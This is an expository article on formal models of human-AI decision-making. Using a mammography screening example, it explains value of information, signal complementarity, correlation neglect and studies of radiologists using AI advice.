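# Formal models of human-AI collaboration and its failures

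## What the models describe and the terms they use

Formal models of human-AI collaboration describe mathematically how a person and an AI system make decisions together. The person may take the AI's advice, check its output, correct it, or leave the decision to it. Most of the tools are older than the AI systems. Economists developed models of advice and delegation for employers and experts, engineers developed information theory for telegraph and telephone lines, and complex-systems researchers developed models of feedback. Researchers now use these tools to work out when a joint decision should be better than one made by either partner alone, and why human-AI pairs often do worse than the better partner alone.

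### The parts of a decision

One medical example is enough to define most of the terms. A physician looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and receives an AI's assessment of the same image. She then either recalls the patient for further tests or sends her home until the next screening.

The state is the unknown fact that the right decision depends on, in this case whether the woman has cancer. A signal is anything observed that changes the probability of the state. In the clinical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the physician's signal combines her training, her experience and what she notices in the consultation, while the AI's signal draws on textbooks, past records and similar patients. The AI's recommendation is therefore one more piece of evidence for her to weigh. The decision is whether to recall the woman or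 send her home. The loss is a number that measures how bad that decision is, given the state. Suppose the loss is 50 for a missed cancer, 1 for a needless recall and 0 for a correct decision. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from the mathematics.

Y is the state, H the person's signal, A the AI's signal, d the decision and L(Y, d) the loss. A decision rule assigns a decision to every combination of signals, and its expected loss is the average loss over all the cases where it is used.

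The models in this literature share the same parts, with small changes. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) maximises a score where others minimise a loss, which changes only the sign. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) treats as standard a workflow in which the person commits to a first judgement before consulting the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the two signals and adds uncertainty about the quality of the AI's signal.

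### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The prior is the probability of the state before a signal arrives, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(cancer | flag) = P(flag | cancer) × P(cancer) / P(flag)

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic figures from a Swedish randomised trial of almost 106,000 women. With AI support, screening caught 80.5% of cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity). In 1.55 women per 1,000, screening missed a cancer that was found before the next round or within two years of the last, known as an interval cancer. If those 1.55 are the missed 19.5%, about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer. These figures describe the whole procedure, including the radiologists' work. For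 convenience, the running case uses them from here on as the accuracy of an AI's flag, without making a claim about any real system.

Out of 100,000 women, the counts would then be:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 644 | 1,488 | 2,132 |
| AI does not flag it | 156 | 97,712 | 97,868 |
| Total | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |

The prior is 0.8%. The posterior is 644 / 2,132, or about 30%, after a flag and about 0.16% without one. Most flagged women are healthy even though the AI rarely flags a healthy woman, because healthy women outnumber the others by 124 to 1.

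With the losses above, recall is the better choice whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1 in 51, or roughly 2%. The prior is below that threshold and the posterior after a flag is well above it, so a flag changes what the physician should do. Hullman and colleagues insist that a decision should be judged by whether it was the best choice given the information available, not by its outcome, so a good decision can turn out badly. A physician who knows only that the AI raised no flag is right to send the woman home, even though 156 out of 100,000 such women have cancer.

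### Entropy and mutual information

Probabilities describe one woman at a time. For a measure of how much a signal reveals in general, the models borrow from Shannon (1948), who in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* defined the entropy of an uncertain quantity. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The cancer diagnosis, at p = 0.008, has about 0.067 bits, since "no cancer" is nearly always the right guess.

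The Scholarpedia article *Mutual information* explains uncertainty as the number of yes-or-no questions that a guesser with the best strategy would need. This number can be a fraction, which is easier to understand as an average over many cases. For example, to identify every cancer among 100,000 women, a guesser who groups her questions cleverly needs about 6,700 questions instead of 100,000, or about 0.067 per woman.

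Mutual information is the entropy before the signal minus the average entropy after it. In the running case, the physician is nearly sure that the woman is healthy, so she starts with only 0.067 bits of uncertainty. Without a flag, her uncertainty falls to 0.017 bits. With a flag, it rises to 0.88 bits, because she is now much less sure that the woman is healthy. Weighted by how often each outcome happens, the average remaining entropy is 0.036 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.032 bits (the difference is calculated before rounding), or a little under half of the original uncertainty. Shannon proved that the average entropy after a signal can never exceed the entropy before it, although a single signal, such as the flag here, can leave a person less certain.

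The number of bits a signal carries does not depend on the stakes of the decision. Suppose a missed cancer were only twice as bad as a needless recall. The physician should then recall a woman only if her probability of cancer is above one third, and even a flag from the AI does not raise it that high. The AI's signal would still carry 0.032 bits, but it would never change a decision. The two ways of measuring do agree under log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Amin and colleagues show that the largest reduction in expected log loss a signal allows is equal to its mutual information.

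### Principals, agents and games

So far, only one party has had choices to make. When several parties choose and each one's result depends on what the others do, economists call the situation a game, and describing it requires a few more terms.

The principal is the party for whom a decision is made, and the agent is the party that makes it or carries it out. One party can hold both roles. For example, the physician is the hospital's agent and, when she hands scans to an AI, the AI's principal. The "interests" of an AI in such a model are whatever objective its behaviour promotes, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Private information is anything relevant that one party knows and another does not, such as how closely the physician looked at the image. When effort is burdensome and nobody can observe it, a party is tempted to put in less, which economists call moral hazard.

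A message is credible when the receiver can learn something from it because the sender would not send it in all circumstances. If an AI flagged every scan, the probability of cancer after a flag would still be 0.8%, however urgently the flag was worded.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party would gain by changing only its own. It is stable but not necessarily good. Suppose physicians stop checking an AI because it seldom errs, and its vendor stops paying for improvements because nobody notices the remaining errors. If neither would gain by changing course alone, this is an equilibrium, though a poor one for patients. An externality is an effect of a choice, good or bad, on people other than the one who makes it. For example, a physician who recalls every borderline case for more tests protects herself from blame but makes other patients who need those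 tests wait longer.

### Five arrangements

A person and an AI can divide a decision in five basic ways.

| Arrangement | In the screening case | Whose choice takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The physician reads the scan without AI | The physician's |
| AI alone | Software reads the scan, and its output is the decision | The AI's |
| Person advised by AI | The physician sees the AI's flag and then decides | The physician's |
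| AI overseen by person | The AI decides, and the physician may inspect and overrule | The AI's, unless she steps in |
| AI acting for the person | The physician sets terms in advance, and the AI reads scans and books tests within them | The AI's, within her terms |

Under both advice and oversight, a physician can see the same image and the same flag on her screen. If she does nothing, the scan waits for her under advice, but the AI's decision stands under oversight. "AI alone" is used mainly for comparison. When an AI acts for someone, that person is the principal, who chooses what to delegate and on what terms, and who may have goals that the AI does not share.

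Real systems mix these arrangements. In the trial that Gommers and colleagues report, the AI advised radiologists by marking suspicious findings, and it also decided which scans would get one reader and which would get two. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% in the comparison group, where two radiologists read each scan without AI, at the same specificity. The trial does not show whether the combination was complementary, meaning better than both the person alone and the AI alone, because it had no group in which the AI read alone.

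### Four sources of failure

Information may be redundant or missing. If the AI has learned to detect in the image exactly what an experienced physician sees, its flag gives her almost no new information, however accurate it is. If both lack the information that the patient's mother and sister had breast cancer, no way of combining their judgements will account for it.

A person may also have the information but use it badly. Amin and colleagues separate this failure from the first with an identity that holds for squared error, log loss and related measures. The gain from adding an AI equals the marginal value of its advice (the value of both parties' information together, minus the value of the person's alone) minus a penalty for how far the person's actions are from the best use of the signals. When the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the physician would have done better without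 the AI. Hullman and colleagues further divide bad use into four steps at which a person can make an error. A physician might start from the wrong prior and think that cancer is five times as common as it is. She might misread the display. She might update wrongly, for instance by taking the 80.5% sensitivity for the probability that a flagged woman has cancer. Or she might arrive at the correct 30% but, tired at the end of a long list, send the woman home anyway.

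In other cases, the AI or the physician has information but cannot pass it to the other. The AI may compute a great deal about an image but report only a single flag. The physician may have noticed something in the consultation that the software has no field for. With a minute per scan, she also cannot check much of what the AI reports.

The last source is differing interests. A vendor that fears lawsuits over missed cancers may tune its product to flag too much, and a hospital that pays by the scan may get hurried readings. More information alone does not fix this, because the better-informed party may use it to serve its own interests.

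These failures need different remedies. Training physicians to weigh a flag correctly does not help when the flag only repeats what they already know, and a clearer display will not align a vendor's interests with a patient's. All four failures can also grow over time and across many users. A physician who relies on the flag for years gets less practice at reading scans. One AI used in a hundred hospitals may miss the same kind of tumour in all of them, whereas physicians working separately will tend to miss different tumours.

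### What a model can and cannot establish

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who gathers her own information after seeing the AI's advice. The advice does "gross harm" if it lowers the value of her decision before subtracting the cost of gathering information. The paper shows that this cannot happen when there are two possible states, and constructs an example with three in which it does. So a physician choosing between "cancer" and "no cancer" is safe from this particular harm, but one who must also tell slow-growing tumours from aggressive ones may not be. The result does not show how often real advice does such harm.

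Amin and colleagues analyse people who give the AI's evidence full weight but overlook that some of it repeats their own. They leave the measurement of that overlap to future work. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-outcome version of the model to a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model. Full weight is a reasonable assumption, but these people gave the AI's information only a little over a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. How far they noticed the overlap remained uncertain, because this dataset contained little of it. The weight people give to AI has to be estimated from data, and this estimate from quiz questions does not carry over to radiologists in the clinic.

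Experiments in turn depend on models. To show that people misuse advice, a researcher has to know what the right use would have been, and the participants must have had enough information to find it. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a person decides whether to book a flight that an AI predicts will be late. If the person never learns how common delays are, there may be no correct answer. Of the 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions in their sample that drew conclusions about flaws in human judgement, only 10 had even one treatment that gave participants enough information to find the right answer.

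## What AI advice is worth to someone who already has information

To tell whether a physician wasted an AI's advice, a researcher first has to know how much the advice could have helped her. The value of information supplies that figure. Amin and colleagues define it for any signal S as

v(S) = L₀ − (lowest expected loss of any decision rule that uses S)

where L₀ is the lowest expected loss that anyone can reach by treating every case alike. The value is never negative, because a decision rule can always ignore the signal. It is also a ceiling, since a user who misreads the signal gains less than v(S).

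In the screening case, a missed cancer counts as a loss of 50 and a needless recall as a loss of 1. Without a signal, the best policy is to send all 100,000 women home, which misses 800 cancers for a loss of 40,000. A physician who recalls exactly the women the AI flags misses 156 cancers and recalls 1,488 healthy women, for a loss of 9,288. The value of the flag is the difference, 30,712, or about 0.31 per woman. If the loss from a missed cancer were only 2, the flag would never change a decision, so its value would be zero.

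These figures assume a physician who knows nothing except how common cancer is. A real one has looked at the image and perhaps met the patient. What matters to her is the marginal value of the AI's advice:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

Here v(A,H) is the value of both signals together. A benchmark tests an AI by itself, so a better score is evidence of a higher v(A). A hospital that buys the AI to assist its physicians needs to know v(A|H), the value the AI's signal adds to the information the physicians already have.

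For two common loss functions, the value of information is a familiar statistical quantity. Suppose the state is the diameter of a tumour and the loss is the square of the error. The best guess is the average diameter given what the physician knows, and the expected loss that remains is the variance. So v(S) is the variance before the signal minus the average variance after it. If diameters have a variance of 36 mm² and a scan cuts this to 9 mm² on average, the scan is worth 27 mm². Under log loss, the expected loss that remains is the entropy, so v(S) equals the mutual information.

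### Better information for every decision

An ideal decision-maker never does worse with an extra signal, whatever the loss, because she can discard it. This means that v(A|H) cannot be negative. The argument requires her own information to stay the same, which it does not when advice changes what she goes on to find out, as in *Does AI Help or Harm?*

David Blackwell proved in 1951 that signal A is at least as valuable as signal B in every decision problem exactly when B is a garbled version of A. B is garbled if someone could produce it from A by discarding detail or adding noise, without using any more information about the state. If an AI scores scans from 1 to 10 and flags everything above 7, the flag is a garbled version of the score, so no ideal physician would prefer the flag to the score.

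Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of signals unranked. Suppose a second AI catches 95% of cancers but clears only 90% of healthy women. It would miss 40 cancers and flag 9,920 healthy women, for a loss of 11,920, compared with 9,288 for the first AI. But if each missed cancer adds 200 to the loss, the second AI's loss is 17,920 and the first's is 32,688. The losses are equal when each missed cancer adds about 73, so two hospitals that disagree about the harm of a missed cancer could reasonably buy different products.

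Even where Blackwell's ordering ranks two signals, the ranking may not hold for someone with information of her own. Suppose one AI is right on a random 90% of images, while another is right on the 60% that come from a newer scanner and wrong on the 40% that come from an older one. A physician who cannot tell which scanner produced an image should prefer the first AI for every decision. If she can tell, she should prefer the second, because she can reverse its answer on the older scanner's images and be right every time. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, worked out when one signal is more valuable than another regardless of what else the user can see. Every outcome of the better signal must either reveal the state or determine the other signal's outcome. The score from 1 to 10 passes this test against the flag, but the 90% AI fails it against the 60% AI. The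 test is strict, and when neither of two AIs passes it against the other, a buyer has to consider what the users already know.

### When one source raises or lowers the value of another

The marginal value of advice can be higher or lower than its value alone. Two signals are complements if v(A|H) is greater than v(A), and substitutes if it is smaller. (This is a relation between signals. Complementarity, as defined earlier, is a relation between the performance of a pair and that of its members.)

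Amin and colleagues illustrate complements with a disease that affects 0.1% of people. The physician and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. Among a million people, 1,000 are ill. Either source alone flags 700 of them along with 9,990 healthy people, so a person it flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill. Both sources flag 490 of the ill and about 100 of the healthy, so a person flagged by both has an 83.1% chance.

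Suppose a missed case and a needless treatment are equally bad, so that treatment makes sense when the probability of illness is above 50%. Neither source alone justifies treatment, so each has a value of zero. With both, the physician treats 490 ill people and gives about 100 needless treatments, a gain of 390 per million. The AI's marginal value is that entire gain, even though its value alone is zero.

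This result depends mostly on the errors being independent. If the AI repeated half of the physician's false alarms, two flags would mean only a 9% chance of disease. In the extreme case, the AI only rereads an X-ray that an expert has already read, and its marginal value to her is close to zero.

Whether two signals are complements also depends on the decision. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements only if each raises the other's value in all decision problems, and substitutes only if each lowers it in all of them. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, object that most pairs can be either. For example, two weather observations may be substitutes for one decision and complements for another.

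Suppose the same physician and AI move from screening to a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, and nothing else changes. Per 1,000 patients, a physician with no signal loses 500 whether she treats everyone or no one. Following one source leaves 150 missed cases and 5 needless treatments, a loss of 155, so each source alone is worth 345. With both, the best rule is to treat whenever either source flags a patient, which cuts the loss to 55. The AI now adds only 100 to what the physician achieves alone. Since that is less than the 345 it is worth by itself, the two sources are substitutes in the clinic, although they were complements in screening.

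Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) explain the difference in *All Substitution Is Local*. A signal can lower the value of another only if it would sometimes change the decision by itself. In the screening case, the physician's flag alone never justifies treatment, so v(H) is zero and v(A|H) equals v(A,H), which cannot be less than v(A).

A signal that does change decisions may still be a complement. Shah and colleagues' example has three states, three actions and two signals, of which the first helps to identify state 1 and the second helps to identify state 2. They vary only the prior:

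- At one prior, the first signal never changes the decision, yet it raises the value of the second by a quarter.
- At another, each signal changes decisions alone, but they bear on different choices, and the second becomes 2.25 times as valuable.
- At a third, both bear on the same choice, and the value of the second falls from 2.5 to less than 0.1.

An AI that looks redundant in a trial on referred patients may therefore still be worth having in screening, and the reverse.

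### Measuring overlap

Amin and colleagues model how much of an AI's information a physician already has by building both the physician's and the AI's signals from a common pool of cues. A cue is a small piece of evidence, such as a shadow on an image or a value in an old record. The state Y is a number with a bell-shaped distribution, the loss is squared error, and each cue equals Y plus its own independent noise. The physician's signal H is the average of her cues, and the AI's signal A is the average of its cues.

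The overlap coefficient λ measures how strongly the errors in the two signals move together:

λ = Cov(H, A | Y) / Var(H | Y)

Suppose the physician has h cues, the AI has a, and they have c cues in common. The noise in each cue has variance σ², so H has variance σ²/h. The two errors covary only through the shared cues. Each shared cue has weight 1/h in H and 1/a in A, so the covariance is cσ²/(ha). Dividing this covariance by the variance of H gives λ = c/a, the share of the AI's cues that the physician already has.

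An ideal user would then strip out the part of A that she could have predicted from H. What remains is (A − λH)/(1 − λ), whose errors are unrelated to hers. Its precision, meaning one divided by its variance, is

τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

where τ_A and τ_H are the precisions of the two original signals. Precisions of independent signals add up, so with a prior precision of τ₀ the marginal value is

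v(A|H) = 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) − 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_new)

In a worked example, the prior has a precision of 1 and each cue has a precision of 0.1. The physician has 20 cues and can choose between two AIs.

| | Cues used | Of these, already hers | λ | v(A) | v(A\|H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI | 25 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.048 |
| Narrow AI | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The broad AI would score higher on any benchmark that tests each AI on its own. To this physician, the narrow one is worth almost twice as much, because it has ten cues that are new to her and the broad one has five. Someone with no medical knowledge should still choose the broad AI. Developers who make an AI better at what experts already do will raise its score without helping experts much.

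Amin and colleagues also prove that, for an ideal user, a more accurate AI always has a higher marginal value if overlap stays the same. They argue that overlap stays roughly the same from one generation of models to the next. Suppose the physician has 200 of the 1,000 cues an AI can reach. If each generation draws its cues at random from these 1,000, she will already have about 20% of them, whether the AI draws 300 or 900.

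That conclusion depends on both the random draw and an unchanging pool. Amin and colleagues point out that new sensors or new kinds of data would enlarge the pool, and that overlap would change if physicians shifted their attention to other evidence. The random draw seems to me the less realistic assumption, because training data are not a random sample of medical evidence.

A model trained on textbooks and past reports would probably learn first what physicians write about most, which is what they already know. Overlap would then start near 100% and fall as the model improved. With a model trained first on laboratory data, overlap might instead start low and rise. Once that model had learned everything that was new to the physician, further progress would raise its benchmark score without raising its marginal value to her. Amin and colleagues report no measurements of overlap across model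 generations that could show which pattern occurs.

### Information that decisions leave unused

Hospitals don't have a list of the cues their physicians use. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman don't need such a list. They treat people's recorded decisions as a signal because, they reason, any information a person uses must eventually show up as variation in her decisions. The unused value of another signal, such as an AI's prediction, is the best payoff achievable with both the decisions and that signal, minus the best payoff achievable with the decisions alone.

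Researchers estimate the value of AI advice from past cases in which they know the person's decision, the AI's signal and the truth. They train one statistical model to predict the truth from the decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the signal. For each case, they work out the best action under each prediction. They then average the difference in payoff between the two actions across all cases. Swapping the roles of person and AI shows what the person could add to the AI.

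The method can overstate what an AI adds when decisions are coarse. A physician may estimate two women's chances of cancer at 0.1% and 1.9% and send both home. Because her decisions are identical, an AI that distinguishes the two women appears to give her new information, even though she already knew they differed.

Guo and his co-authors applied the method to chest X-rays from a Boston teaching hospital. They trained five image models to detect cardiac dysfunction and compared them with radiologists' written reports on a test set of 12,229 images. Every model captured at least 20% of the total available value that the human decisions had not exploited. The total available value is what an ideal user could achieve with the reports and all five models' predictions. The reports also added value to every model's predictions.

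The 20% probably overstates what the radiologists missed. A rule-based tool reduced each report to one of three labels (positive, negative or uncertain), which discarded most of what the radiologist had written. The models were also trained directly on the blood test results that served as ground truth, whereas the radiologists wrote their reports for clinical use.

The researchers also checked whether one model was best in Blackwell's sense. With two possible states, this only requires comparing the models at every probability threshold at which a decision might change. They tested thresholds 0.01 apart, and a model called VisionTransformer was slightly better than the others at all of them. A hospital could therefore choose it without first agreeing on how bad a missed diagnosis is.

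An experiment on house prices tested whether unused value predicts how much people gain from an AI. The 421 participants estimated prices from six features, two of which the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people understood. The two AIs had similar average errors, 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first had much more to add to human guesses.

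The result was less clear than the theory would suggest. Across all conditions, the first AI reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the second by 5.96, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first AI reduced errors more than the second, by 6.94 points compared with 5.31, only when the display highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked. People seem to have needed help finding the useful information, even though it was available in every condition.

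*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier study of fake videos by the same team, Guo, Hartline and colleagues, shows what such help might target. A flickering face was the feature with the most unused value for people and the least for the AI. Showing people the AI's prediction reduced the gap, but they could still have used the flicker much better. The method covers only recorded features, so it cannot detect a clue that nobody labeled.

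### What calibrated predictions alone can guarantee

All of these estimates need records of the person's judgement, the AI's output and the truth for the same cases. Many organisations have less than that and may know only that each party is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance turn out positive. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked what a rule for combining two or more calibrated predictions can guarantee.

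One theorem covers yes-or-no questions where every error counts equally. A combination rule takes the parties' probabilities and returns yes or no, always giving the same answer for the same probabilities. A rule counts as reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party in every possible setting. The theorem shows that only rules that essentially always follow the same party meet even this weak requirement. Averaging the probabilities doesn't meet it, and neither does following whoever is more confident.

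A small example with 40 patients shows how a sensible rule can do worse than both parties:

| Patients | Physician's probability | AI's probability | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| 15 | 7% | 20% | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| 15 | 20% | 7% | 1 |

Both parties are calibrated (the 7% is 1 in 15), and each alone classifies 33 of the 40 patients correctly. When they disagree, the average of their estimates is 40% and the more confident party's estimate is 20%, so both rules classify everyone as "not ill" and get only 32 right. Peng and colleagues' proof is similar. For each party, they build a setting in which the rule wrongly overrules that party, and then they combine these settings.

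This does not contradict Blackwell's result, which assumes a decision-maker who knows the joint distribution of the two signals and the state. A fixed combination rule does not use that knowledge. If the AI is calibrated, the outcome occurs in 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, but the rate may be different in the subset of these patients to whom the physician gives 60%.

The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, it is always right. One party can therefore make the decisions by default while the other overrules only errors it is certain about, not those it is 95% sure of. Few people or AI systems can honestly claim calibrated certainty, so in practice this exception may cover only the most obvious mistakes.

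Peng and colleagues identify two other ways to succeed. One is for the parties' predictions to be independent, which is why a majority vote of independent jurors can be more accurate than each juror alone, but independence is hard to guarantee when a physician and an AI look at the same image. The other is to learn from data how the parties' combined predictions relate to the truth. The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible settings, so it does not show how often averaging fails in real clinics. Past cases can show what works in a particular clinic. In the example, records would show that 6 of the 10 patients on whom the parties disagreed were ill. Predicting "ill" whenever they disagreed would get 34 of the 40 patients right, more than either party alone, but the same rule could fail in a clinic where the parties make different mistakes from those in the example.

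## How people misuse informative advice

An AI's advice can have a high marginal value, v(A|H), and still make a physician's decisions worse if she uses it badly. In symbols, the identity of Amin and colleagues mentioned earlier is

gain from the AI = v(A|H) − penalty

The gain is the physician's expected loss when she decides alone, minus her expected loss when she also sees the AI's signal and makes the best decision given both signals. The penalty is the average distance between her actual decision and that best decision, measured with the same loss function. Suppose she estimates the diameter of a tumour, the loss is squared error, and the gain is 4 mm². If her estimate is always 3 mm away from the best one, the penalty is 9 mm², and the AI raises her expected loss by 5 mm².

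For squared error, the identity follows from a property of averages. The best estimate is the average diameter among all patients with the same two signals, and deviations from that average cancel out across these patients. An estimate 3 mm away from the average therefore has a mean squared error exactly 9 mm² above the unavoidable minimum.

The same argument works for a whole class of losses, which mathematicians call Bregman losses. Each one comes from a curve φ that bends upwards everywhere. The loss of decision d in state y is the height of the curve at y above the tangent drawn at d:

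L(y, d) = φ(y) − φ(d) − φ′(d)(y − d)

With φ(x) = x², this is squared error. Log loss also belongs to the class, but the loss from the screening case, which assigns 50 to a missed cancer and 1 to a needless recall, does not. Under that loss, a wrong belief increases the physician's loss only if it changes her decision. If she thinks a flag means a 10% chance of cancer when it really means 30%, she still recalls the woman, so her error adds no loss. If she thinks it means 1%, she sends the woman home. One can still define the penalty as her actual loss minus the lowest possible loss, but it no longer measures how far off her beliefs are.

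The identity also assumes that the physician uses her own information perfectly when she works alone. Real physicians don't, and experiments compare assisted people with real unassisted ones. The gain in these experiments is the marginal value plus the penalty for using information imperfectly when working alone, minus the same penalty when working with the AI. An AI can help by more than its marginal value if, for example, it corrects a physician who thought cancer was five times as common as it is.

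### Counting the same evidence twice

A physician sees a shadow on an image and suspects cancer. The AI flags the scan because of the same shadow, and she treats the flag as a second, independent opinion. This mistake is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues analyse it in detail using the model of shared cues, in which the overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the physician already has.

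The prior, her signal and the AI's signal have precisions τ₀, τ_H and τ_A, which add up to T. A physician who believes that the signals are independent averages the three and weights each by its precision. Her error is then

(τ₀ × prior's error + τ_H × error in H + τ_A × error in A) / T

Each error has a variance of one divided by its precision. If the errors really were independent, her expected squared error would be (τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A)/T², which is 1/T. But by the definition of λ, the errors in H and A have a covariance of λ/τ_H. That adds 2 × τ_H × τ_A × λ/τ_H to the numerator, so

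expected loss with the AI = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the loss she believes she has. The second is the loss caused by overlap, which is zero when all of the AI's evidence is new to her. This second term is larger than the penalty in the identity because overlap also reduces what an ideal user could gain.

Without the AI, her expected loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI's loss without her is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). Comparing the three gives two thresholds. The advice makes her worse off when the AI's precision is below

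τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

This number is negative when less than half of the AI's evidence repeats hers, in which case even a weak AI helps. The AI alone does better than the pair when its precision is above

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

One of Amin and colleagues' examples sets the precision of the prior and of the person's signal to 1 and the overlap to 0.67. The advice then does harm below an AI precision of 0.68. The pair does best from 0.68 to about 1.10, and the AI alone does best above that. The formulas give these expected losses at one point in each range:

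| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Ideal user | Marginal value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.036 |

The penalty grows as the AI improves, because the person gives more weight to a signal she partly misunderstands, but the marginal value grows faster. At a precision of 1.3, the AI helps her more than before, but she would do even better by accepting its answer. More overlap narrows the range in which the pair does best, and at these precisions that range disappears once overlap exceeds 0.75.

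The harm in this example is small, at most about 2% of the loss she would have alone. The formula implies that double-counting never raises the loss by more than one eighth, even if the AI's evidence is completely redundant. Amin and colleagues don't discuss this limit. The model assumes that the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so greater harm requires another mistake, such as overrating the AI.

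### Whether automation is unavoidable

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "inevitable" as AI improves, because the AI's precision eventually passes the upper threshold. They are explicit about one condition, which is that the person never learns to use the AI better. An ideal user always does at least as well as the AI alone. In this model, then, the person becomes dispensable only because she double-counts. (The model doesn't count the cost of her time, which could be a reason to automate even if she made no mistakes.)

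The claim also holds only if the AI can reach the threshold. Amin and colleagues' model allows for cues that an AI cannot access, such as things a physician notices at the bedside, and these limit its precision. The following example uses their formulas but is not one of their results. Suppose all cues together have a precision of 4 and the prior has a precision of 1. The physician holds half of all cues, the AI can access half, and one tenth of all cues are common to both. The overlap is then 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The AI alone would beat the pair only if its precision exceeded about 6.4, but its precision cannot exceed 2.

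At that ceiling, the physician and the AI each have an expected loss of 0.333 alone. Together they have an expected loss of 0.232, even though the physician double-counts. An ideal user of the same two signals would have 0.231. Replacing the pair with the AI alone would raise the loss by more than 40%, no matter how long the developers kept improving the AI.

Rearranging the threshold shows what separates this case from the earlier one. The AI alone does better than the pair only if the share of the *person's* cues that the AI also has is greater than

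1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_A))

That share must always be more than half. In the example with an overlap of 0.67, the AI takes the lead when it has about 74% of what the person knows. In the new case, it never has more than 20%. Automation therefore seems a realistic endpoint for someone who works only from files an AI can also read. It is much less certain for a physician who talks to her patients, unless new sensors or better records give the AI what she learns from them.

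### Radiologists and an AI from 2019

Radiology is a good test because the person and the AI look at the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in July 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients, drawn from a set of 324. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image.

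Most participants saw each patient once. Another 33 assessed 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of every assessment by its agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

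On a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own assessments scored 0.88, so each source contained information the other lacked. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% and they took about 4% longer per case, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%.

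Average accuracy stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when its prediction was in the middle of the range. It also improved when the radiologists had been unsure without the AI and fell when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal user would not do worse with the AI in any of these groups.

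To find out which mistake the radiologists were making, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs:

log odds with the AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log odds without the AI

For an ideal user, b and d are both 1, and "AI's evidence" means only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The researchers compared this version with one in which she treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own. The second version fitted much better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists seem to have neglected the overlap and also given the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent. Kong and colleagues estimated a similar weight for people answering quiz questions with a language model.

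This combination can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, she puts this patient's chance at 40%, and the AI gives 30%. If the AI usually gives 50% to images that look this suspicious to her, its 30% is reassuring, and she should go below 40%. But 30% is well above the base rate, so it looks like evidence of disease, and with the estimated weights she would raise her figure to about 50%.

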